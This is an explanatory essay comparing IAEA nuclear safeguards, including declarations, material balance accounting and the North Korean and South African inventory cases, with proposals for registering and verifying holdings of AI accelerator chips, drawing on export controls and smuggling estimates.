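# IAEA nuclear safeguards as a model for checking AI chip declarations

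## What nuclear safeguards are and why AI chips are compared with nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, on whether States use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Governments declare their uranium, plutonium and thorium to the Agency. Inspectors then count, weigh, measure and seal the material, monitor it with cameras, and look for anything the governments did not declare. The Agency carried out its first field inspection in 1962.

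In recent years, AI governance researchers have proposed applying the IAEA's method to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. They usually start, as the IAEA does, with declarations of who holds what, and then consider how an outsider could detect a false one. No international system of declarations for AI chips exists, but some possible parts of one do, at different stages of development: national export controls, manufacturers' sales records, and early hardware features that let a remote party verify a chip's identity.

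### What the IAEA verifies

The legal basis for safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The five parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon States. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards (IAEA, 2022). A comprehensive safeguards agreement puts this promise into practice, and nearly all such agreements follow the model text in IAEA document INFCIRC/153.

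Paragraph 2 of that text sets the scope of safeguards. In the words of the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2006, the Agency has "the right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards are applied to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the State's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. The sole purpose is to verify that none of the material is diverted to nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. The State remains responsible for guards and fences. *Viewpoint*, an article Kristine Madden wrote as an IAEA safeguards evaluator, describes safeguards as technical verification measures. They work by making any diversion likely to be detected.

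The nuclear-weapon States are not part of this arrangement. Under "voluntary offer" agreements, they let the IAEA apply safeguards at selected facilities but not to their weapons programmes. This matters for AI chips because the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, have never accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

### One report, from the plant to the inspector

A factory that makes reactor fuel in a State without nuclear weapons might receive a steel cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which enrichment plants ship their product. A standard cylinder holds a little over two tonnes of the compound, including about 1,500 kilograms of uranium. At an enrichment of 4 per cent, about 60 kilograms of that uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

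The plant operator weighs the cylinder, compares the result with the shipper's papers, and enters the cylinder's number, weight and uranium content in the plant's accounts. The entry belongs to a material balance area, a defined area where the operator accounts for all nuclear material that enters, leaves or is present.

The operator reports to a State authority, usually the national nuclear regulator or an office within it. In the European Union, the European Commission does much of this work. The authority checks the entry, puts it into the IAEA's format and sends it to the IAEA as an inventory change report. The model agreement allows thirty days from the end of the month in which the cylinder arrived. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) is the handbook for these authorities. Once sent, the report is the State's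 declaration, meaning its formal statement of what it holds, where, and what has changed. The State is responsible for any errors in it, even those made by the factory.

IAEA staff add the uranium to the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to the records. If the cylinder came from abroad, they also look for the matching report from the State that shipped it. Later an inspector visits the factory and compares the declared figures with the plant's own accounts. She then identifies the cylinder by its number, weighs it, and holds a gamma-ray detector against the steel to estimate the enrichment from the radiation that uranium-235 gives off. Sometimes she takes a sample for the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. If the cylinder is missing or too light, or if the enrichment differs from the declared figure, the IAEA asks the State to explain.

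Inspectors take measurements to try to refute the declaration. A measurement that agrees with it rules out only one way it could be false, while one solid disagreement shows that something in it is wrong. This is why inspectors insist on independent measurements. An inspector who copies the weight from the operator's own display without first testing the scale learns only that the operator's numbers agree with each other.

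### Why ask for a declaration at all

Inspections reveal little unless the State has declared what it holds. Without a declaration, an inspector who counts 212 cylinders in a storage yard has nothing to compare that number with. If the State has declared 214, the inspector has found a discrepancy, and somebody has to account for the other two cylinders.

It also lets the Agency plan. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method. For each State, staff work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a weapon and estimate the time each would take as two years or less, two to five years, or longer. The Agency sets higher detection goals and makes more visits for short routes and for routes that involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest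 version of this procedure to 45 States, and for almost all of them the expected number of yearly field activities stayed level or fell. This planning is far easier for declared facilities than for undeclared ones, because staff can start from a declared plant's technical features when they estimate how quickly a State could misuse it. They lack this information for secret plants, so outside experts helped the Agency define a model undeclared facility with standard processing times.

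There is also a legal reason for requiring declarations. A State that knowingly leaves ten kilograms of plutonium out of its report breaches its agreement, whatever it meant to do with the plutonium. The IAEA's Board of Governors can then report the State to the United Nations Security Council. According to the US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), this step alerts other governments to a possible secret weapons programme. Without a declaration, an accuser would have to show that the material was destined for a weapon, which generally means proving intent. The rule has to be applied with care because clerical errors are common in any large set of accounts, and a mismatch normally leads to a query long before anyone raises non-compliance.

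Inspectors can also use a declaration to check different kinds of evidence against the same claim. A shipping State's report, a satellite photograph of a new building and a dust sample from a laboratory bench have no common units, but each can be consistent or inconsistent with a declaration that a stated amount and type of material is at a stated place.

Some States with little or no nuclear material show what happens without this baseline. Such States can sign a small quantities protocol, which simplifies their obligations. The original version, standardised in 1974, suspended both the State's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify anything there. The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about States that keep the old text, even though they have almost nothing to inspect. The missing report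 is not the only reason, since inspectors also lack access.

Iran is the harder case. Its nuclear facilities came under military attack in 2025. In January 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran that without declarations, reports on the state of the affected facilities and their material, and access to verify them, it could not conclude that no diversion had occurred (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Iran had declared the material in the past, but a declaration stops being a useful baseline once events make it out of date.

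The objection to relying on declarations is that the party with the most to hide writes them, and inspectors who plan from a list tend to visit the places on it. Through the 1980s, for example, the IAEA inspected the material Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site the inspectors visited. The Agency responded by asking states to declare more and by widening its search for undeclared activity, in particular through the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives it more information and access.

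### Correctness, completeness and the scale of the work

Iraq's declared material was largely where Iraq said it was. The failure was that Iraq had not declared everything it should have. Safeguards specialists call a declaration correct if what the State declared is true, and complete if the State declared everything it was supposed to. Inspectors can test correctness by checking the declared items one by one, but testing completeness requires evidence from outside the declaration.

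The IAEA distinguishes the two properties in its yearly conclusions. For some States it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The Agency calls this the broader conclusion, and it covers both properties. For others it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The table sets the IAEA's own summary for 2024 beside the figures from its Safeguards Statement for 2025, as reported in the Egyptian press by El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

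| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States where the IAEA applied safeguards | 190 | 190 |
| Facilities and other locations | over 1,300 | over 1,400 |
| Verification activities in the field | over 3,000 | nearly 3,000 |
| States with a comprehensive safeguards agreement | 182 | 182 |
| of these: conclusion on all nuclear material | 75 | 75 |
| of these: conclusion on declared material only, Additional Protocol in force | 61 | 63 |
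| of these: conclusion on declared material only, no Additional Protocol | 31 | 32 |
| No conclusion, old small quantities protocol | 15 | 11 |

After more than half a century of comprehensive agreements, the Agency vouches for the completeness of declarations in 75 of 182 States, about 41 per cent. This is a reason for caution about expecting a chip registry to reveal hidden chips. The other States are not necessarily hiding anything; the Agency is still evaluating 63 of them.

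The IAEA can count a State among those with a safeguards conclusion even when it could draw no conclusion about some of that State's nuclear material. It drew conclusions for 179 States in 2025, and the eleven with the old protocol make up the rest of the 190, so Iran must be among the 179. Yet at the Board meeting of June 2026, Australia noted "with grave concern" that the Agency could draw no conclusion on previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including the stock of highly enriched uranium (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026).

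Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the equipment and evidence behind these verdicts as more than 24,000 seals verified in 2025, nearly 1,400 cameras, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 purchased satellite images. An older IAEA fact sheet, from about 2021, lists 918 staff and contractors, a regular budget of 138.6 million (the Agency budgets in euros) and 18.9 million in extra contributions. The Agency then had 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards, so the regular budget came to roughly 105,000 for each. Its 3,011 field verifications took 13,612 days, or about four and a half days each.

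IAEA safeguards are cheap by the standards of arms control, but their funding is precarious. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the Agency's annual budget, and both have been paying late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Director General, warned that the Agency could not meet its legal obligations without large payments soon.

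### AI chips, and what their records could establish

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. The best known are the data-centre chips made by the American company Nvidia, such as the H100 from 2022. Developers link thousands of these chips together, and hundreds of thousands for the largest models.

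The same chips can be used for film recommendations, weather forecasting or weapons research, and governments find it easier to stop hardware at a border than an algorithm. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, citing military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Since 2023 the main test has been total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The licence requirement starts at a score of 4,800. An H100 manages about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The US has since tightened some terms and loosened others.

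An export licence is a judgement about one sale, for which the exporter names the buyer, the destination and the intended use. After the chip leaves, the buyer may resell it, move it or rent out its computing power without any change to the licence file. Proposed ownership records are meant to fill this gap by stating who holds an identified chip, where it is installed and when it changed hands.

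On-chip attestation is a message signed with a secret key held in the chip, which a remote party can use to check the chip's identity or state. A valid reply is evidence that a device holding that key is switched on, and it may also show which software the device has loaded. It doesn't show who owns the device, or which building it is in unless someone adds location verification, for instance by timing the chip's replies to servers at known places.

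In safeguards terms, the ownership record is the declaration and the attestation is a possible measurement. They are easy to confuse because both can carry a digital signature. A company's signature on its list of chips shows that the company wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the list can be false. It still needs to be checked, like the fuel factory's report before anyone has weighed a cylinder.

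An attestation from a chip may not be equivalent to an IAEA measurement. An IAEA inspector chooses her detector and can calibrate it herself, whereas an attestation comes from the chip under inspection, using a key that the manufacturer installed, inside a machine that the owner controls. If the owner can extract the key, or relay the inspector's query to a chip in another building, the attestation is just another statement by the owner. A visit by an official who opens the server and reads the serial number is much closer to what the IAEA does, and US export officers already make some checks of this kind on foreign buyers.

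### The likenesses, and the first differences

The first reason for comparing AI chips with uranium is that both have few producers. Few States can enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced accelerators. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those and depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A verifier could in principle start recording chips as they leave the factory. The similarity is weakening, though, because Huawei designs accelerators that Chinese plants manufacture outside this supply chain.

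AI chips are also like nuclear material in being expensive. An accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so owners already track them, and a holding large enough to matter is hard to keep out of company accounts. Chips can also be counted, as fuel rods and cylinders can, if everyone uses the same unit. Some recent accelerators combine two pieces of silicon in one package, and a server commonly holds eight packages, so a registry needs to define which of these is "a chip" for totals to agree.

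Article III of the NPT also forbids its parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process it, to a State without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material. The treaty thus covers both the seller's restrictions and the buyer's declarations. AI chips have no equivalent arrangement yet. Selling countries impose export controls on their own, and buyers abroad have accepted no general duty to declare their chips.

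The physical differences between chips and nuclear material make chips easier to check in some ways and harder in others. Chips are easier to account for because they are discrete items. Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, some of it sticks in the pipes, and every weighing carries an error, so even an honest operator's accounts never balance exactly. A count of chips should come out as a whole number, so measurement error can't explain a shortfall.

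Measurement is harder for chips than for nuclear material because chips are not radioactive. Gamma rays that pass through a steel cylinder identify the uranium inside, and specks of enriched uranium on a cloth can reveal a process that took place years ago. An accelerator stored in a crate emits no comparable signal. A running H100 draws several hundred watts and gives off heat, but so does any other busy server, and the heat does not show what kind of chip produced it.

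Chips are also not consumed in use. In a reactor, uranium-235 is used up and plutonium forms, so the accounts have to follow the change, and inspectors can sometimes measure how misuse has altered the material. An accelerator that has spent three months training a forbidden model is still the same device, with the same serial number, in the same rack. Its ownership record would be correct throughout, and every attestation of its identity would succeed.

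## Establishing and testing the first inventory

Most States that accept safeguards already hold nuclear material. South Africa had enriched uranium for about fifteen years before it opened all its nuclear material to inspection in 1991, and North Korea had run a reactor for six years before it did the same in 1992. The IAEA needs an opening inventory before it can track changes, and it has to judge that inventory largely from evidence from before its first visit. Anyone starting a register of AI chips would face the same task, because manufacturers have already sold millions of them.

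### How the IAEA sets a baseline

Under the model agreement, a State sends the IAEA an initial report within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The report lists all nuclear material subject to safeguards as of the last day of that month. South Africa concluded its agreement on 16 September 1991, so its list gave its holdings as of 30 September, and it delivered the list on 30 October. Without a common date, material in transit between two plants could be counted twice or not at all.

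Full reporting starts only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. South Africa therefore did not have to list a plant near Johannesburg that turned slurry from gold mines into yellowcake, a crude uranium concentrate, but inspectors visited it anyway.

The State also supplies design information for each facility: its purpose, capacity and layout, the path nuclear material takes through it, and the operator's measurement methods. IAEA staff use this information to divide the plant into material balance areas and choose where to measure, and inspectors compare the description with the building. The plant's capacity also sets an upper limit on what it could have made in its working life. If the declared stock is far below that limit, the State has to explain why.

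Inspectors then test the list through ad hoc inspections, which take place before the Agency and the State have settled detailed rules for each facility. Inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. This does little to help them reach a location that the State left out of the report.

Inspectors study the plant's history to find out whether the State made material that it did not list. The IAEA distinguishes accounting records, which give the quantity and location of each type of material and every change to them, from operating records, which cover how the plant ran and how its staff calibrated instruments and took samples. An operator who wanted to hide a month's output would have to falsify both consistently, along with shipping papers, laboratory results and electricity bills. But old records may no longer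 exist, because agreements require operators to keep them for only five years.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. It sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May. At Yongbyon it had a small reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, and an unfinished plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The plant could reprocess spent reactor fuel, which means dissolving it and extracting the plutonium. North Korean officials said they had done this in a single campaign in the spring of 1990 and had obtained less than 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. They showed this plutonium to the IAEA.

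Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory to collect traces. Analysts can tell from such samples when the plutonium was last purified. Plutonium-241, one of its isotopes, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up from roughly zero. If λ is the decay rate (0.693 divided by 14.3, or about 0.0485 a year), the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 after t years is approximately e^(λt) − 1. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium separated in the spring of 1990 should have shown 11 or 12 per cent in the middle of 1992.

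IAEA analysts concluded from the samples that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which was incompatible with a single campaign. North Korea later admitted to separating a small quantity in 1975 as well, and contamination from that work could in principle confuse the dating. But a mixture of 1975 and 1990 plutonium would appear to date from between those years, so mixing cannot explain the 1991 date.

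The IAEA also found inconsistencies in the waste. Product and waste from the same campaign come from the same fuel, so traces of plutonium in the waste should have the same mix of isotopes as the product, but the mixes did not match. North Korea probably had plutonium that the IAEA had not seen, as well as waste from undeclared fuel.

The declaration was easy to refute because it specified one campaign, one season, an amount and a source of fuel. If officials had admitted to three campaigns and understated the yield, the dates would not have contradicted the declaration. Similarly, a company that declares only a total of 10,000 accelerators gives outsiders very little to test. Listing each chip's serial number, supplier and delivery date creates many more ways for a false entry to conflict with other evidence.

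The dates did not show how much plutonium was missing. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* gives a worst case of 8 to 9 kilograms from the Yongbyon reactor. Some American intelligence agencies added 1 to 2 kilograms from a smaller research reactor supplied by Russia, while others and the IAEA estimated that it contributed a few hundred grams at most. The estimates therefore ranged from a laboratory quantity to enough for a weapon.

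The waste could have narrowed the range, because it retains radioactive fission products in proportion to the amount of fuel the plant processed. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, one outside the normal routine, of two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT.

The only other way to reconstruct the history was to measure selected fuel rods from the reactor. Fission products build up in fuel as it is used, so the measurements could have shown whether the fuel was the original load or a replacement. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the core without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed, and the inspectors lost the chance to make these measurements.

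### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

The Agency accepted South Africa's inventory despite discrepancies that were much larger in kilograms. In September 1991, soon after inspectors exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member States, asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. The resulting report was the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

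Between December 1991 and August 1992 an IAEA team held five meetings with the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC). The AEC first offered operating records from its decommissioned Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made the country's highly enriched uranium (HEU, uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The team did not consider this enough, and went on to obtain the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a larger plant that made low enriched uranium, and the history of all material flows, including imports. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, and the team was lucky that nobody had destroyed them. There was too much to read in full, so the team checked random samples for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated.

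The main calculation was a uranium-235 balance. Enrichment concentrates some of the uranium-235 in the product and leaves the rest in depleted uranium, known as tails. It neither creates nor destroys the isotope, so the feed should contain as much uranium-235 as the product and tails together. The team calculated this balance for the pilot plant and found an "apparent discrepancy", but did not publish its size.

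In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1994) inferred South Africa's inventory of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from outside. The plant had produced about 370,600 kilograms of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 per cent, compared with 0.711 per cent in natural uranium. About 945 kilograms of uranium-235 must therefore have gone into the product. After excluding the tails from starting up the plant and making reactor fuel, Cochran attributed about 752 kilograms to HEU.

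The AEC had publicly put the uncertainty in this quantity at 526 kilograms, at two standard deviations, and said that this was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran concluded that South Africa had reported between 88 and 105 kilograms less than the balance implied. That is about four times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made.

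The tails were the weak point. They sat in some 600 cylinders, filled in layers, and the AEC had never weighed or analysed them accurately because the plant's managers thought them nearly worthless. Their uranium-235 content had ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent over the years. If the true average was 0.48 per cent instead of 0.456, the whole discrepancy disappears, and the stated uncertainty in that average was three times as large as this shift. (Cochran's abstract gives the overall uncertainty as 256 kilograms, but the tails figures produce 526.)

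The balance could not show whether any HEU was missing, so the team had to rely on other evidence. The electricity data, operating parameters, feed and product registers, and records of which parts of the plant were running agreed with one another and with the declared output over fifteen years. The HEU on the list matched the amount that the pilot plant had sent for conversion and fuel fabrication. Inspectors analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium and saw every location they asked to visit. The IAEA concluded that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, which is weaker than saying that it was complete.

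I think accepting South Africa's inventory was reasonable only because the records were so varied. They still had one gap: the AEC would not identify the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium, so the team never saw the shipping documents for it. Poor measurement was enough to explain the mismatch in South Africa's inventory. The North Korean mismatch was about a tenth as large, perhaps a few kilograms, but the Agency could not let it pass because a weighing error could not explain a second and third date of separation.

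South Africa's initial inventory also contained no reference to its nuclear weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT. The IAEA team had visited two of the places involved. At Pelindaba it went into Building 5000, which the AEC called an abandoned facility for reactor experiments and which Cochran thinks was probably where early weapons work took place. At an Air Force range in the Kalahari it saw a metal shed with a large concrete ramp on the floor. South Africa had drilled shafts for a nuclear test at its Kalahari site in the 1970s.

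The inventory of material could still be accurate, since South Africa had melted down the weapons and returned the HEU to the AEC. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three officials who took part, describes the verification. The IAEA added nuclear-weapons specialists to its team for this work after the disclosure. Like South Africa's inventory, an opening list of AI chips would leave out their past use.

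### Two ways to list the chips already sold

An authority compiling an opening inventory of AI chips could ask holders to declare what they have, or start from manufacturers' production and shipment records.

The stock of AI chips is large and hard to measure. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, which give a chip's computing speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, gives about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. This figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but not Huawei. Because it counts all sales, it is higher than the total for chips that still work.

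Filings from holders resemble a State's initial report. They are the only direct source for where a chip is now and who controls it, even if it has changed hands several times. But a holder who bought smuggled chips has a strong reason not to file, and a holder in a country outside the scheme has no duty to. Small owners may never hear of the requirement. The same chip can also be counted twice, for example when a data-centre operator and the cloud company that rents the machines both report it. Epoch AI made a similar error in its estimates. Until a correction in April 2026, it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the category for all other owners, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

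Manufacturers' records are better for finding out which chips exist. They come from a handful of companies, cover chips whose owners would rather stay hidden, and can include serial numbers. They are much weaker for tracing chips after the first sale. Manufacturers often sell to companies that assemble servers, which sell to cloud providers or resellers, so the first buyer may never have switched the chip on. The records also miss later resale, breakage and scrapping, and every chip from a manufacturer that doesn't take part.

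Outsiders have to estimate what these records contain. Nvidia does not consistently publish its sales by chip, so Epoch AI divides the company's revenue among chip types, using prices and remarks in earnings reports. Epoch also has to interpolate to estimate sales up to a given date, because Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters. An authority with the legal power to demand shipment files would avoid both problems for Nvidia, provided the files still exist. US export rules require companies to keep transaction records for five years, the same period as in safeguards agreements, so records of the first H100 sales, from 2022, could be discarded as early as 2027.

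Comparing the two lists would be more useful than relying on either alone. The number of chips shipped should equal the number declared, plus those scrapped, plus those in warehouses or in transit, and any difference needs an explanation. Scrapped chips could be the equivalent of South Africa's tails, because they are worth little and their owners may not bother to record them. With 20 million H100-equivalents shipped, miscounting scrapped chips by about 3 per cent of all shipments would create an error as large as the best central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

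Serial numbers give the authority an option that the South African team did not have. If the records are good enough, it can check individual chips instead of totals. It can list each chip that a manufacturer shipped but no holder declared, then ask the first buyer where it went. The trail can still end at a shell company that has closed.

Something like this comparison already exists for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is over a third of the imports. Nobody has shown in court that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. An inspector can use a mismatch like this to decide where to ask questions, as with the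 apparent discrepancy at the South African plant.

An authority could also use something like design information, because a data centre's floor space, cooling and power supply limit the number of chips it can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. US prosecutors used this kind of reasoning when they charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion in servers through another company. They alleged that the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the servers. Electricity records would also expose a site that uses far more power than its declared chips need, although other servers could be the reason.

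Completing the first inventory quickly matters more for chips than for uranium. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If annual sales kept growing at that rate, the chips sold in the year after the cut-off date would have 1.5 times the computing power of all the chips sold before it. A slow inventory would therefore be badly out of date when it was finished. But a gap in it would matter less each year, whereas plutonium that a State hid in 1992 is still usable today.

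### Estimating the smuggled share

Chips that reached China in breach of US export controls are the most likely to be missing from holders' filings. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had arrived this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the diverted chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of the diversion had come to light, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers (between 38 and 150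 in 2024) by the volume each might handle, then allowed for buyers who used no dealer. This gave 700,000.

Averaging the two calculations narrows the interval, but probably overstates how much is known, because some of the same smugglers appear in both and Epoch could not tell how far the chips that reporters found on sale in China overlapped with those in the Supermicro indictment. Estimates from other analysts add little independent support. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the first, for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from their figure, and Epoch borrowed from their model for its dealer calculation.

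| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025, partly projected | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The chip counts are closer together than the computing totals, because Epoch assumed that smugglers had moved a larger share of newer, faster chips. A register therefore needs to record chip models as well as the number of chips.

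Evidence from sources other than smuggling cases is more limited. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could differences in how the two customs services classify goods or record their origin. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Such records can prove that particular chips arrived, but finding 56 chips is of little help in estimating a total in the hundreds of thousands.

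China's chip stock can also be estimated from what its AI services need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that running them takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously, or about 431,000 installed if the chips are busy 55 per cent of the time. A training cluster adds about 128,000. The total, about 560,000, is a minimum, so it is consistent with the stock of around 2 million that Epoch's figures imply. But the gap between the two is larger than Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips, so the demand figure can't be used to confirm or refute that estimate.

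An authority that wanted these chips in its opening inventory would have to make it safe to declare them. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, but a Chinese company that filed their serial numbers would give American prosecutors a way to trace its suppliers. The IAEA faced a similar problem when South Africa refused to name the sellers of its imported uranium. The Agency let the names stay secret and checked the material itself, but it lost the chance to compare South Africa's figures with the sellers'. A chip authority could offer holders the same terms for chips acquired before the cut-off date, but it would also lose the chance to compare their figures with the sellers'.

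## Keeping the books on transfers, physical counts and unexplained differences

An opening inventory goes out of date with the first shipment, so the IAEA keeps it current through bookkeeping. Operators record every change, and States report the changes. About once a year, each operator stops to count what it has. The count may differ from the books because of theft, a leak, a clerical error or an imprecise scale, and the accounts alone rarely show which.

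### Where one account ends and the next begins

Each account covers one material balance area. The model safeguards agreement requires a boundary that lets the operator determine the amount of nuclear material in every transfer into or out of the area and, when necessary, the physical inventory, which is the amount actually present. The IAEA often divides a plant that processes powder or liquid into several areas, because a loss in one workshop would be hard to notice in the total for the whole site. Small users such as university laboratories can share one "catch-all" area covering many locations in a country.

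Operators take their figures at key measurement points, where the nuclear material is in a form they can measure. Some are for flows, such as the scale where uranium cylinders arrive or the tank where waste leaves. Others are for stocks, such as a storeroom of finished fuel. If a State asks, the IAEA can draw a special area around a commercially sensitive process and account only for the material that enters and leaves it.

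A data-centre building would make a natural accounting area for chips. The loading dock would be the point for counting transfers, and the server halls and spare-parts cage would hold the stock. Server assemblers' warehouses and the depots that repair broken boards would need their own accounts, or chips would drop off the books whenever they passed through. Small holders could share a catch-all account. A company that wanted to keep its cluster's wiring secret might accept an account that covered only the chips entering and leaving the building.

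### The three reports

States send the IAEA three kinds of accounting report for each area. One of these, the inventory change report, lists increases and decreases batch by batch, with a two-letter code for the cause of each, such as an import, a domestic shipment, radioactive decay or the disposal of measured waste. States report plutonium to the gram and natural uranium to the kilogram.

The operator counts the nuclear material and lists every batch present that day, with its identity and quantity. IAEA inspectors use this physical inventory listing to verify the inventory at the same time or soon after. They cannot check everything on the day of the count. Many power reactors now run for eighteen months between refuellings, so inspectors may have to leave the fuel in a sealed core on the books and check it when the reactor is next opened.

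The material balance report starts with the previous physical inventory, adds increases and subtracts decreases to reach the book inventory, and then compares that with the new physical inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF). A State must send the report within thirty days after the count, even for an empty area.

Nobody may overwrite an old figure. A correction is a new entry that identifies the earlier one, so the IAEA can see what changed and by how much. A chip register would need the same rule, because an owner who could edit past entries without leaving a record could hide any later discrepancy.

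### Measured here, or copied from the sender

A reported quantity may come from the operator's own instruments or from the paperwork that arrived with the material. Only a new measurement checks the sender's figure, so each batch carries a one-letter code showing where its figures came from. The IAEA defines the four codes in the second column below; the chip counterparts are suggestions.

| Code | Nuclear material | A counterpart for chips |
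|---|---|---|
| M (measured) | The operator measured the batch in this area | Staff opened the server and read the serial number |
| N (measured elsewhere) | The figure comes from a measurement in another area | Staff copied the number from the supplier's packing list |
| T (tagged) | This area measured and reported the batch earlier and has not repeated the measurement | Staff carried the number forward from their own last reading |
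| L (labelled) | Another area measured the batch; this one has already reported it and has never remeasured it | Staff carried forward a number that they had only ever copied |

The codes are coarse, so an operator who weighs the uranium but accepts the sender's figure for its enrichment still enters M. In a chip register, a warehouse that counted the boxes and took the serial numbers from the invoice could similarly report a delivery as checked. Management software can list the serial numbers of running chips in minutes without anyone opening a server, but it runs on the owner's machines, so a register would do well to give its readings their own code.

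### Matching the two ends of a transfer

A shipment between two areas should produce two entries, a decrease in one account and an increase in the other. The IAEA pairs these entries, for shipments within countries and across borders, in a procedure called transit matching. Every six months it sends States the results and asks about the entries it could not pair.

States also give advance notice of larger exports, normally at least two weeks before the exporter prepares the material for shipping. The five nuclear-weapon States have promised to notify the Agency when they send nuclear material to States without nuclear weapons. Under the model agreement, one of the two States is responsible for the material throughout the journey, and responsibility passes from the exporting State to the importing State no later than when the material reaches its destination.

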